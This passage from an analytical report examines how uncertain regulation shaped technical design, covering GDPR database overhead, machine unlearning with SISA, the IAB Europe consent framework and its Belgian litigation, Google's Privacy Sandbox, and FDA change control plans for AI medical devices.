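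The databases also needed more storage. In the benchmark's default setting, each 10-byte item of personal data has 25 bytes of metadata, so Redis needed 3.5 times the space of the personal data alone. PostgreSQL needed almost six times the space because it also stored indexes for searching the metadata. The ratio would be far lower for a database of photographs or long documents.

Those indexes show why it is hard to choose a structure early. Adding just two of them, for purpose and user, cut PostgreSQL's throughput on an ordinary test to 33% of the original. But the indexes helped when people exercised their GDPR rights. Redis had none, so it had to search the whole database for one person's records, which took time proportional to the database's size. PostgreSQL slowed only moderately as the database grew. A developer who chose Redis for its speed before 2016 had unknowingly chosen a structure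 that handles these requests badly.

These results are closer to an upper limit than to the typical overhead, because the researchers chose a strict reading of the law, made minimal changes and didn't try to optimise the results. They also didn't build a new database for comparison, so the experiments measure the overhead of the features but not how much of it a company would have avoided by including them from the start.

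### The reading sets the cost

Shah and colleagues distinguish real-time compliance, in which a system completes each legal task immediately, from eventual compliance, in which it completes the task later. The GDPR's text can be read to allow either, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of database.

| Open point | Strict choice | Looser choice |
|---|---|---|
| When must a log entry reach the disk? | Before the operation finishes: about 5% of original throughput | Within a second: about 30% |
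| How soon must expired data go? | In under a second, with a new deletion routine | In nearly three hours for 128,000 keys, with Redis's original routine |
| How soon must a requested deletion be complete? | Within seconds, the target in GDPRbench | Within 180 days, the limit Google Cloud gave its customers |

A service that runs on one unmodified Redis server would need 20 servers under the strict reading of the logging duty and three or four under the looser one, assuming the work divides evenly among machines. The code is almost the same under both readings, and the difference comes from a setting that a developer could change in minutes. That makes logging a good candidate for an adjustable module while the rule is unsettled. A decision not to log reads at all is harder to correct, because the missing entries can't be recovered.

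Regulators have still not fully settled how quickly controllers must erase data. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Nearly eight years after the GDPR began to apply, the board said it might issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for back-ups.

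Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about back-ups. Many controllers had no specific procedure and waited until a new back-up overwrote the old one, for instance after a month. Others had trouble deleting data from older systems or large cloud services. Some replaced the personal data with random characters, which left the structure of the back-up intact.

The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may be unwise, since a back-up is meant to restore a damaged system faithfully. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores. A developer can add this as a small, separate component without redesigning the back-up, but it works only if the organisation can still match each request to the right records.

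Other controllers tried to anonymise data, so that it could not be linked to a person, instead of deleting it. Some only masked part of the data, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Large organisations did not consistently use better methods than mid-sized ones. Each authority chose which controllers to contact, so the inquiry found recurring problems but could not measure how common they are across Europe.

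### What firms did with their data

Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to study how companies responded, though the records show only quantities. The study covered about 37,000 firms that operated only in the EU or only in the United States. It compared the change in EU firms after May 2018 with the change in similar US firms to cancel out trends common to both.

Two years after the GDPR began to apply, EU firms stored about 26% less data than comparable US firms and used about 15% less computing. Part of the storage gap may come from EU firms adding data more slowly rather than deleting data. The researchers could not see which data the firms kept or how they used it.

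Taken at face value, the two figures imply that EU firms used about 14% more computing for each gigabyte they stored. Extra logging and encryption could have caused this, but so could deleting old files that nobody was processing. Either way, the increase is far smaller than the slowdowns in the database experiments, which suggests that few firms applied the strictest reading of the GDPR to all their data.

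The economists estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data. Software firms faced the largest increase, at 28%, and manufacturers the smallest, at 15%. Larger firms were less affected than smaller ones. Because data is a small part of what firms spend, total production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry.

That estimate covers costs that vary with production and leaves out one-off spending, such as most system redesign work. Surveys cited in the study put total compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Labour made up between a fifth and a half of the total, followed by technology, consultants and training. None of these figures separates out the cost of changing a system's architecture.

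### Erasing a record from a trained model

Personal data can also survive in machine learning models. A company may delete a customer's record from every database and still use a model trained on that record. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a single record can influence every later step, and developers cannot simply subtract its effect afterwards.

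The safest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, but this is expensive. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a structure that limits how much a company has to retrain. Under their strict standard, the range of models that could result after unlearning must be identical to the range that could have resulted if the record had never been included.

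Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Developers divide the training data into separate parts, or shards, and put each record in only one of them.
2. They train one model on each shard in isolation, without passing information between the models.
3. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

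With 20 equal shards, developers who delete one record have to retrain only one model, on a twentieth of the data. They can reduce the work further by restarting from the last copy saved before the model trained on the slice containing that record.

The advantage shrinks when many requests arrive together. If 20 random requests come in one batch, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so on average about 12.8 of the 20 shards need retraining. In general, with S shards and K requests, the expected number is S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

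| Random deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

This fits the researchers' finding that the benefit of sharding disappears once the number of requests exceeds about three times the number of shards.

The value of the design again depends on how much delay the law permits. Suppose the 20 requests arrive over a month. If the company must act on each one immediately, it has to retrain an ordinary model 20 times. With SISA, it retrains a twentieth of the system 20 times, which equals one full training run and reduces retraining by 95%. If the company may process all the requests together, the ordinary model needs one full run and the SISA system needs 64% of one, a reduction of only 36%. A developer who builds shards in anticipation of a strict rule therefore gains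 much less if regulators turn out to allow delay.

In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63-fold for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45-fold for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36-fold. The share of images whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses also fell by more than 19 percentage points, because each model saw too few examples of each category.

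Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy. In a test with ten shards, the system's first guess was right about four percentage points less often than that of an undivided model. However, the deletion guarantee then covers only the new training data. If the public data contains personal information, the company still faces the problem of removing it from the starting model.

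Developers must choose SISA before training begins. A company that has already trained one model on all its data can't divide that model into shards and would have to start again. The company must also accept lower accuracy and keep up to 1,000 saved copies in the tested set-up, even though few people may use their right to erasure.

### What regulators have decided about models

When Bourtoule and colleagues published their method, it was unclear whether the right to erasure applied to models, but they assumed that it should. Shah and colleagues, writing in the same year, read Article 17 as covering personal data but not the insights derived from it. A company could have found support for designing systems that erased personal data from both storage and models, or from storage alone.

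At the Irish authority's request, the EDPB addressed part of the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it, so a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Some models cannot qualify because of what they are designed to do, such as imitate a particular person's voice.

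The opinion gives developers a reason to aim for anonymity, because the GDPR does not apply to operating a model when no personal data is involved. This holds even if the developer used personal data unlawfully during training, as long as the resulting model is anonymous. Failure can have serious consequences. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, points out that authorities can order a company to delete its training data or even the model.

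The EDPB listed unlearning among optional measures that can help a company show that its interest in using the data outweighs the harm to the people concerned, but did not require companies to retrain a model after every erasure request. Other optional measures include replacing names with false ones before training, filtering the model's output, and waiting between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can object. Waiting takes much less work than unlearning because the company can remove a record before training on it.

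The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called data protection by design an essential safeguard for AI models but left Article 25, the GDPR provision that requires it, out of its analysis. In February 2026 it was also still preparing guidelines on anonymisation, following a September 2025 ruling by the EU's top court. Without those guidelines, developers have a legal test for anonymity but limited guidance on which technical evidence will satisfy it.

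### Unlearning in 2026

Researchers are still developing SISA, but mostly for modest tasks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers. Removing data from large language models is harder. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), retraining them or trying to remove a large body of text from them is prohibitively expensive and can damage their performance.

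Many methods for language models therefore adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had forgotten something. Researchers dispute whether this counts as unlearning. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term for language models.

The legal and technical standards also test for different things. SISA guarantees that a particular record had no influence on the model, whereas the EDPB's test for anonymity depends on what someone can extract from the model. An adjusted model might pass the EDPB's test without meeting the strict definition of unlearning. And even if a company perfectly unlearned one web page about a person, its model could still reveal the same facts if it had also learned them from other pages.

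For a language model, finding a person's data can be as hard as removing it. Someone who requests erasure may appear in thousands of documents that other people wrote, and few training sets label passages with the names of the people they concern. The problem now extends to AI agents, which the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also covers. An agent that keeps notes about its users holds personal data outside the model's parameters. A developer can delete those notes by ordinary means if each one identifies the person it concerns.

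## What became of the consent and advertising systems built on early readings of the GDPR?

Before the GDPR applied, online advertising companies had to work out how a website could ask a visitor's permission on behalf of hundreds of other firms. IAB Europe, the industry's trade association, created a shared format for recording consent that is still in use. Google tried to replace tracking itself with new browser functions but later abandoned most of them. Specifications and court records directly document how both designs worked and changed, but evidence of motives comes mainly from the companies' own statements.

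### How the consent string works

Many websites auction their advertising space while the page loads, a process called real-time bidding. Companies representing thousands of advertisers receive data about the visitor, such as location, age and recent purchases, and bid to show an advertisement. Most of these companies have no page of their own where they can ask the visitor for permission.

IAB Europe brought the industry together to work on the problem in February 2017, ten months after the EU adopted the GDPR. Its *Cookie and Vendor List Format* dates the first version of the format to 19 December 2017 and describes it as a work in progress, designed for testing. IAB Europe released *Transparency & Consent Framework specification launches global as industry participation increases* on 24 April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply.

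The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) works in three steps:

1. On a first visit, a program called a consent management platform asks which purposes and which companies the visitor accepts.
2. The platform encodes the answers as a short line of characters, now called the TC String, and stores a cookie, a small file, in the visitor's browser.
3. Companies in the auction receive the string. Each one has a number on a shared list of vendors, and looks up that number to see what the visitor has allowed.

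In the original format, the first 150 bits recorded details such as the time, the language and the screen on which the visitor answered, followed by a yes or no for each of up to 24 purposes. The remaining bits recorded the visitor's choices about vendors. In the specification's example, a visitor accepts all but one of 2,011 vendors. Using one bit per vendor would take 2,011 bits, but the format could store "yes, except number 9" in 30 bits. The whole record then fit into about 34 characters, short enough to send with every auction request.

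This compactness limited what a visitor could express. A vendor had permission for a purpose if its own bit and the purpose's bit were both set to yes, and the purpose bits applied to all vendors. Suppose a visitor wanted to let company A personalise advertisements and company B measure their audience, but not the reverse. The string would need a yes for both purposes and both companies, which would also permit the two uses the visitor had refused.

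The designers also acknowledged that the format did not distinguish withdrawn consent from consent never given, and that it contained no full legal audit trail. They first stored the string in a third-party cookie, which they wrote was not a long-term solution.

### The Belgian case

Complaints about the TCF reached Belgium's data protection authority (DPA) from 2019. Its February 2022 decision concerned version 2.0, which IAB Europe had published in August 2019. According to the DPA's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022), the TC String was personal data because a company could link it to a visitor's IP address, and IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing it. The DPA also found that the information shown to visitors was too vague. IAB Europe had failed to build in adequate checks on whether the recorded choices were genuine, which breached the duty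 of data protection by design.

The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for correcting the framework. It also banned participants from relying on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use a person's data without consent if the company's interest outweighs the person's, though the person can object.

All of this depended on whether IAB Europe, which wrote the rules but did not run the auctions, was a controller, meaning that it was legally responsible for the data. Townsend Feehan, its chief executive, told the trade publication AdExchanger that regulators had never raised that possibility in years of discussions. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

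In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (March 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that a TC String is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier, such as an IP address, by reasonable means. A trade association that sets binding rules for such strings can be a joint controller even if it never sees the data, provided it influences the processing for its own purposes. But it is not automatically responsible for what other companies later do with a visitor's data.

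In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision because of procedural errors, then examined the case itself and reached most of the same conclusions (Brussels Court of Appeal, 2025). It confirmed the fine and the infringements, including the breach of Article 25, but rejected the finding that IAB Europe was responsible for the auctions. It noted that IAB Europe tested each consent platform's software once, in advance, and did not validate individual consent strings. The court held that only such validation could stop vendors from falsifying consent.

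Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) emphasised its "limited role", while Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) presented the judgment as a verdict on the consent model behind tracking-based advertising. Some press coverage, such as MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025), went further than the ruling. The court did find infringements, but it ruled on version 2.0 of the framework and said it had no jurisdiction over the version then in use.

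The corrective plan fared worse than the fine. The Belgian authority approved it in January 2023 but suspended the deadline two months later, after another appeal. In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval as well, because parts of the plan assumed that IAB Europe was responsible for the auctions. IAB Europe was therefore still under no enforceable plan almost four years after the fine. IAB Europe (2026) reported that the authority would have to issue a new, narrower decision.

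### What changed and what stayed

IAB Europe had nevertheless revised the framework while the case was pending. It released version 2.2 in May 2023, partly in response to the plan and partly because other regulators had objected to the same practices. IAB Europe's *FAQ* (2023) describes the changes.

| Part of the framework | Before version 2.2 | From version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for personalised advertising and content | Consent or legitimate interest | Consent only |
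| Legal basis for some other purposes, such as selecting advertisements with limited data | Consent or legitimate interest | Consent or legitimate interest |
| Number of vendors on the first screen | Optional | Compulsory |
| Withdrawing consent | No one-click rule | One click, if one click was enough to consent |
| "Reject all" button on the first screen | Optional | Optional |
| Format of the string | Core fields and vendor bits | The same, apart from one renamed field |

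The revisions mostly changed what platforms display and which options vendors can register. These were easy to change because the structure of the consent string did not depend on them. Websites did not have to ask their visitors for consent again.

In version 2.2, IAB Europe also dropped a requirement to keep records of consent and let each participant choose how to prove it, because national regulators still recommended different methods five years after the law began to apply. An early announcement of the project, as reported by Netimperative, had promised consent records and an audit trail.

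The string later proved ambiguous. Vendors may use data for a few "special purposes", such as preventing fraud, without giving visitors a chance to object within the framework, but only if the platform has told visitors about the vendor. Under version 2.2, a zero in the string's legitimate interest field could mean either that the visitor had objected or that the visitor had never seen the vendor's name, and some vendors could not tell which.

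IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) describes the repair. Since 1 March 2026, every new consent string has had to include a segment listing the vendors that the consent platform disclosed. Platforms that had kept a record of those vendors could update their old strings. The others had to wait until each visitor made a new choice.

Google helped enforce the change through its advertising systems. It warned publishers that requests with new strings in the old format might receive only "limited ads", which gives websites a commercial reason to follow IAB Europe's format, separate from any legal one. The shared list still had 953 vendors in October 2026, according to *Global Vendor List* (Rijo, 2026), although the designers had expected about 2,000 at the start.

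### Was a shared framework the only workable answer?

The industry's case for a shared consent format is based on the number of companies in each ad auction. Every company needs a legal basis for using a visitor's data, but usually only the website has direct contact with the visitor. The website therefore has to ask on behalf of all the companies and pass on the answers in a form they can all read. No official format existed in 2018. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework V2.0* (2019) states its aim as standardizing notices and signals so that the advertising supply chain could keep functioning in line with the GDPR.

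The Belgian authority accepted much of this. It argued in court that real-time bidding would be unlawful without the TCF, because nobody could obtain or demonstrate consent for such fast operations. It concluded that the framework exposed people to a mass exchange of their data instead of protecting them from it. The two sides disagreed more about whether the auctions should continue in that form than about whether they needed a shared signal.

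Critics object to both the advertising and the consent banners. Amnesty International called on the industry to abandon advertising based on surveillance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, whose senior fellow Johnny Ryan was among the complainants, calls the banners "consent spam" in *European Court of Justice finds IAB Europe responsible* (2024). Advertisers could have chosen advertisements by the content of the page, which requires far less information about the reader. Publishers feared this would reduce their revenue, but that commercial objection doesn't show that the law left no alternative.

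Even someone who accepts the need for a shared format can fault this one, because IAB Europe could have foreseen in 2018 that it would need some check on forged strings. The GDPR's final text already required security and data protection by design. IAB Europe had much less reason to foresee that it would count as a joint controller. It argued that it should not be fined because the referral to the Court of Justice proved the law had been unclear. The Market Court upheld the fine, agreeing with the authority that IAB Europe had known of the risks to the string's integrity and had been negligent.

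IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) also warned that a broad definition of "controller" would discourage other organisations from developing standards, since every standard-setter has some interest in the market it serves. The Court of Justice limited that risk by ruling that a standard-setter is not automatically responsible for later uses of the data.

### What the banners did to people's choices

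Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored 6,579 websites drawn from the 500 most popular in each of the 28 countries then in the EU. By the end of May 2018, 62.1% displayed a cookie notice, about 16 percentage points more than in January. Many sites already had notices because an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for most cookies that a service does not strictly need.

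Few consent notices offered a fair choice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent platforms. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three of its minimal conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

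The same team tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed options on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the effect of removing the button was large. The TCF's 2023 rules still left that button optional.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with far more participants, more than 80,000 visitors, though all on a single German website. People interacted most with notices at the lower left of the screen. They accepted tracking more often when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to select categories or companies. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party services if sites asked separately about each purpose and ticked nothing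 in advance.

More recently, some sites have let visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying for access. *Explaining consented data* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the 99.9% consent rate that such sites record with a "real" rate of between 0.16% and 7%. The TCF accommodates these sites too, and its string is the same whether a visitor agreed willingly or to avoid a fee.

Moving the consent choice into the browser would let people make it once instead of on every site. The Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation with rules on browser settings in January 2017, before IAB Europe began work on its framework. Legislators never agreed on it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so a developer who had waited those eight years for the law would have gained nothing.

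The Commission tried again in November 2025, in the same package as its proposal to delay the AI Act. Websites other than those of media companies would have to respect machine-readable choices sent by a browser, and after a user refused a request, websites could not repeat it for six months. Websites would still need to pass the user's choice to advertisers, so the consent string could remain even if a browser signal replaced the banner. The *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”*, published in October 2026 by DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, still pointed to gaps in EU law on transparency and user control.

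### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google also moved advertising functions into the browser, for different reasons. A third-party cookie is stored in the browser by a company other than the website being visited. An advertising company present on many sites can read its cookie on each one and so track the browser across them. In January 2020, Google announced that it would remove these cookies from Chrome within two years. It developed a set of replacements called Privacy Sandbox.

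One replacement, Topics, had Chrome work out a user's interests. Each week, the browser compared the sites visited with a public list of several hundred topics, such as fitness or travel, and kept the five that came up most. When an advertising company asked, Chrome returned up to three topics, one for each of the previous three weeks, without listing the sites visited. Chrome replaced a topic with a random one 5% of the time, so that no company could be certain of a user's interests. A company could receive a topic only if it had recently encountered that browser on a site about the same topic.

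No European law required Google to build the Privacy Sandbox. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent for third-party cookies but does not ban them, and Chrome still had to ask European users to opt in to the Sandbox's Topics feature. Privacy law made cookies less dependable for advertising because people could refuse them, and stricter rules seemed likely. But Google also had strong commercial motives. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking many third-party cookies, and Google needed a browser that could compete on privacy without damaging its advertising business. According to Android Authority, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the project's name "deceiving" because one company would do the tracking instead of many.

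Removing the cookies could protect privacy by reducing tracking by outsiders, but it could also harm competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating in January 2021 because it was concerned that the change would weaken rival advertising companies while Google kept the data from its own services. In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google, including a promise not to remove the cookies until the authority's concerns had been resolved.

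Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies several times. The new functions became generally available in 2023 and 2024, but in mid-2024 Google said it would keep the cookies and give users a choice about them. On 22 April 2025, it confirmed that the cookies would stay. MarTech's *Google's Privacy Sandbox* describes this as the end of the project's reason to exist. On 17 October, Google announced that it would retire Topics and most of the other components. AdExchanger reported that the British authority released Google from its commitments at the same time.

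Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* attributes the decision to low adoption and industry feedback about the technologies' expected value. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Google had removed the main reason to adopt them. Advertising companies had little to gain from rebuilding their systems around Topics while the old cookies still worked. Those that adopted it early had prepared for a change that didn't happen. Google scheduled the removal of the code from Chrome for July 2026.

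## How does expected review by regulators shape AI medical devices?

The maker of a medical device usually has to satisfy a regulator or an independent assessor before the first sale, so it designs the product for a review whose standards may still be changing. Advertising companies, by contrast, could start using a consent format and defend it in court later. Official guidance shows what device makers could plan for, and approval records show how long they waited. The only direct evidence of what they built is a few published descriptions of individual products.

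### Why most medical AI models are locked

US law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. For most Class I devices, the maker only has to register with the FDA. The maker of a Class II device usually files a 510(k), an application to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A Class III device usually needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. If a device is new but not especially risky, its maker can use a De Novo request to ask the FDA to place it directly in Class I or II.

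Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for PMA. Most AI devices take the cheaper route. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports that 510(k) applications accounted for 94.6% of the 168 Class II devices with machine learning that the FDA cleared in 2024.

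In the EU, a notified body assesses devices above the lowest risk class. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation typically places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*), so most diagnostic AI needs this assessment.

The US and EU systems both approve a particular version of a product. If a maker retrains its model on new scans, the new version may give a different answer for the same patient, and the evidence on file is for the old version. In the US, a maker must file a new submission before it sells a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the EU, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment. The AI Act will add a test for "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says this test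 has no direct equivalent in device law. A maker may then have to assess the same update under both laws.

Makers usually avoid the problem by selling a locked model, which changes only when they issue a new version. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, describes marketed devices as generally locked even though machine learning models could keep adapting. Freyer and colleagues attribute this largely to the paperwork and cost of reassessment. Their explanation is based on expert judgement rather than a count of companies that gave up on a learning system, and one of the experts works for the device maker Philips. A locked model is also easier to test and repair, so some makers would probably lock theirs even without regulatory review.

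A static model can slowly become less accurate when a hospital gets a new scanner or its mix of patients changes. A better version may be ready long before the maker can sell it.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it first proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the section took effect without further rules. In the FDA presentation *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) confirmed that makers could submit plans while the guidance was still a draft. The agency issued that draft for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, which a 2025 text has replaced (Innolitics, *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024). A developer who held off from the discussion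 paper until the first final version would have waited more than five and a half years.

In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described three parts of a plan:

- **Description of modifications:** each change the maker intends to make, and whether it will happen automatically or by hand, at every site or only at some.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
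- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The officials illustrated this with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to work faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If the retrained model processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as before, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If the maker also wants to change the dose of the drug that makes tissue visible to the camera, it must make a new submission, because the dose is not in the plan.

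The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. Plans may include automatic updates, but the agency considers these more complex and suggests that makers set firm limits on them. The August 2025 guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A device with a plan is therefore more likely to use a series of locked models than one that learns continuously.

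A maker that wants a plan has to make some structural decisions before its first application. One is to keep a set of test cases away from the engineers who train the model, so that it can compare later versions fairly. A company that has already trained on all its data may have to collect new cases. Another is to separate the parts it expects to change. Beacon Biosignals, which makes software for analysing sleep recordings, obtained a plan that covers signal preparation, the model, the processing of its output and the signal quality check, according to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* (2024). Such a plan is easier to write for a modular product, although the published summary does not show whether Beacon chose its structure for that reason.

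### One device and its first update

In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, through a De Novo request, together with a change plan. The software analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and can help doctors who would otherwise consider a biopsy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes IMVARIA staff, describes the first update.

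Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. The engineers trained the two models separately and then combined them. If the extra information is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the system uses version 1 alone.

Fibresolve's plan has two parts, while the FDA's guidance recommends three. The first lists the types of change IMVARIA may make. The second, called the Algorithm Change Protocol, sets out how the company must develop and test them. It required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1 and to be "non-inferior" to it. IMVARIA therefore had to show, with high statistical confidence, that any loss in sensitivity or specificity was less than 10 percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of people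 with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with IPF | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without IPF | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

These percentages mean that version 2 correctly flagged three more patients with the disease and correctly cleared three more without it. An improvement this small could be due to chance, but version 2 passed because the test required only that it not be much worse than the original. The margin is generous enough that, with confidence intervals this wide, a version that measured nearly five points less sensitive than the original would also have passed this comparison, though it might have missed the separate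 minimum of 30% sensitivity.

The team used the same patients as the study that supported the original authorisation. This made the comparison cheap and precise, but it did not test version 2 on patients from other hospitals.

The old model remains in the product as a separate component, which resembles the hidden modules that Clark and Baldwin recommend for uncertain conditions. The plan may not have caused this choice, because the researchers say they kept the old model for patients who have no lung capacity reading. The plan did limit their tests, though. They did not measure how much age, sex and lung capacity each contributed, because that would have required models beyond the two versions in the plan.

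### Why do so few devices have a plan?

Fibresolve is unusual in having a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans.

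The average for those three years probably understates current interest, because the first final guidance appeared only in December 2024. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Such counts rely on imperfect records. The FDA's database and the device's individual summary disagreed for nine of the 34 devices, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much decline would trigger retraining.

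One possible reason for the low numbers is that a plan may not save time. The FDA encourages makers to discuss a plan with it before they apply. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, asked in an interview with Medtech Insight whether this extra step would cancel out the benefit. He also mentioned the shortage of public examples and the advice to include only a "limited" number of changes, a word that reviewers might interpret differently. Oyster compared the plans to an older FDA programme that lets accredited outside organisations review applications. Despite years of legislative attention, that programme's share of 510(k) submissions fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020.

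Other explanations do not assume that the scheme is flawed. Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a maker that expects only minor updates has no use for a plan. Some makers cannot predict what they will want to change, a problem that Freyer and colleagues consider common for innovative AI. A plan also applies to only one version of a device, so if the maker makes a significant change outside the plan, it must resubmit the plan for review with the modified device.

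The FDA can authorise a device after its maker withdraws a weak plan, so the fear that such a plan will doom the whole application seems less justified. Inexperience also doesn't seem decisive, because Dabek's team found the process generally accessible to companies with different amounts of experience. The team concluded that other barriers remain, but these are unidentified because its figures come from FDA records, which include who obtained a plan but not why others didn't.

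### The cost of being first

Doubt about what an application should contain can delay a product even when the law is settled. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first device of each new kind with those that followed. The study used 30 years of FDA data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The first devices spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for first devices and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

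Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a technology works and uncertainty about the content and format of the application. Her results suggest that uncertainty about the application delayed approval more than uncertainty about the technology.

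This gives a developer a reason to let a competitor go first. The 510(k) route strengthens that reason because the maker of a later device can name the earlier one as its equivalent. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with delays doing the most harm to firms that are short of money.

The study covers devices such as coronary stents and predates most of the AI devices now on sale, so the 34% figure may not hold for software. The increase in radiology change plans after the final guidance fits the same pattern, although general growth in medical AI could explain part of the increase.

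### Decision support and the artificial list

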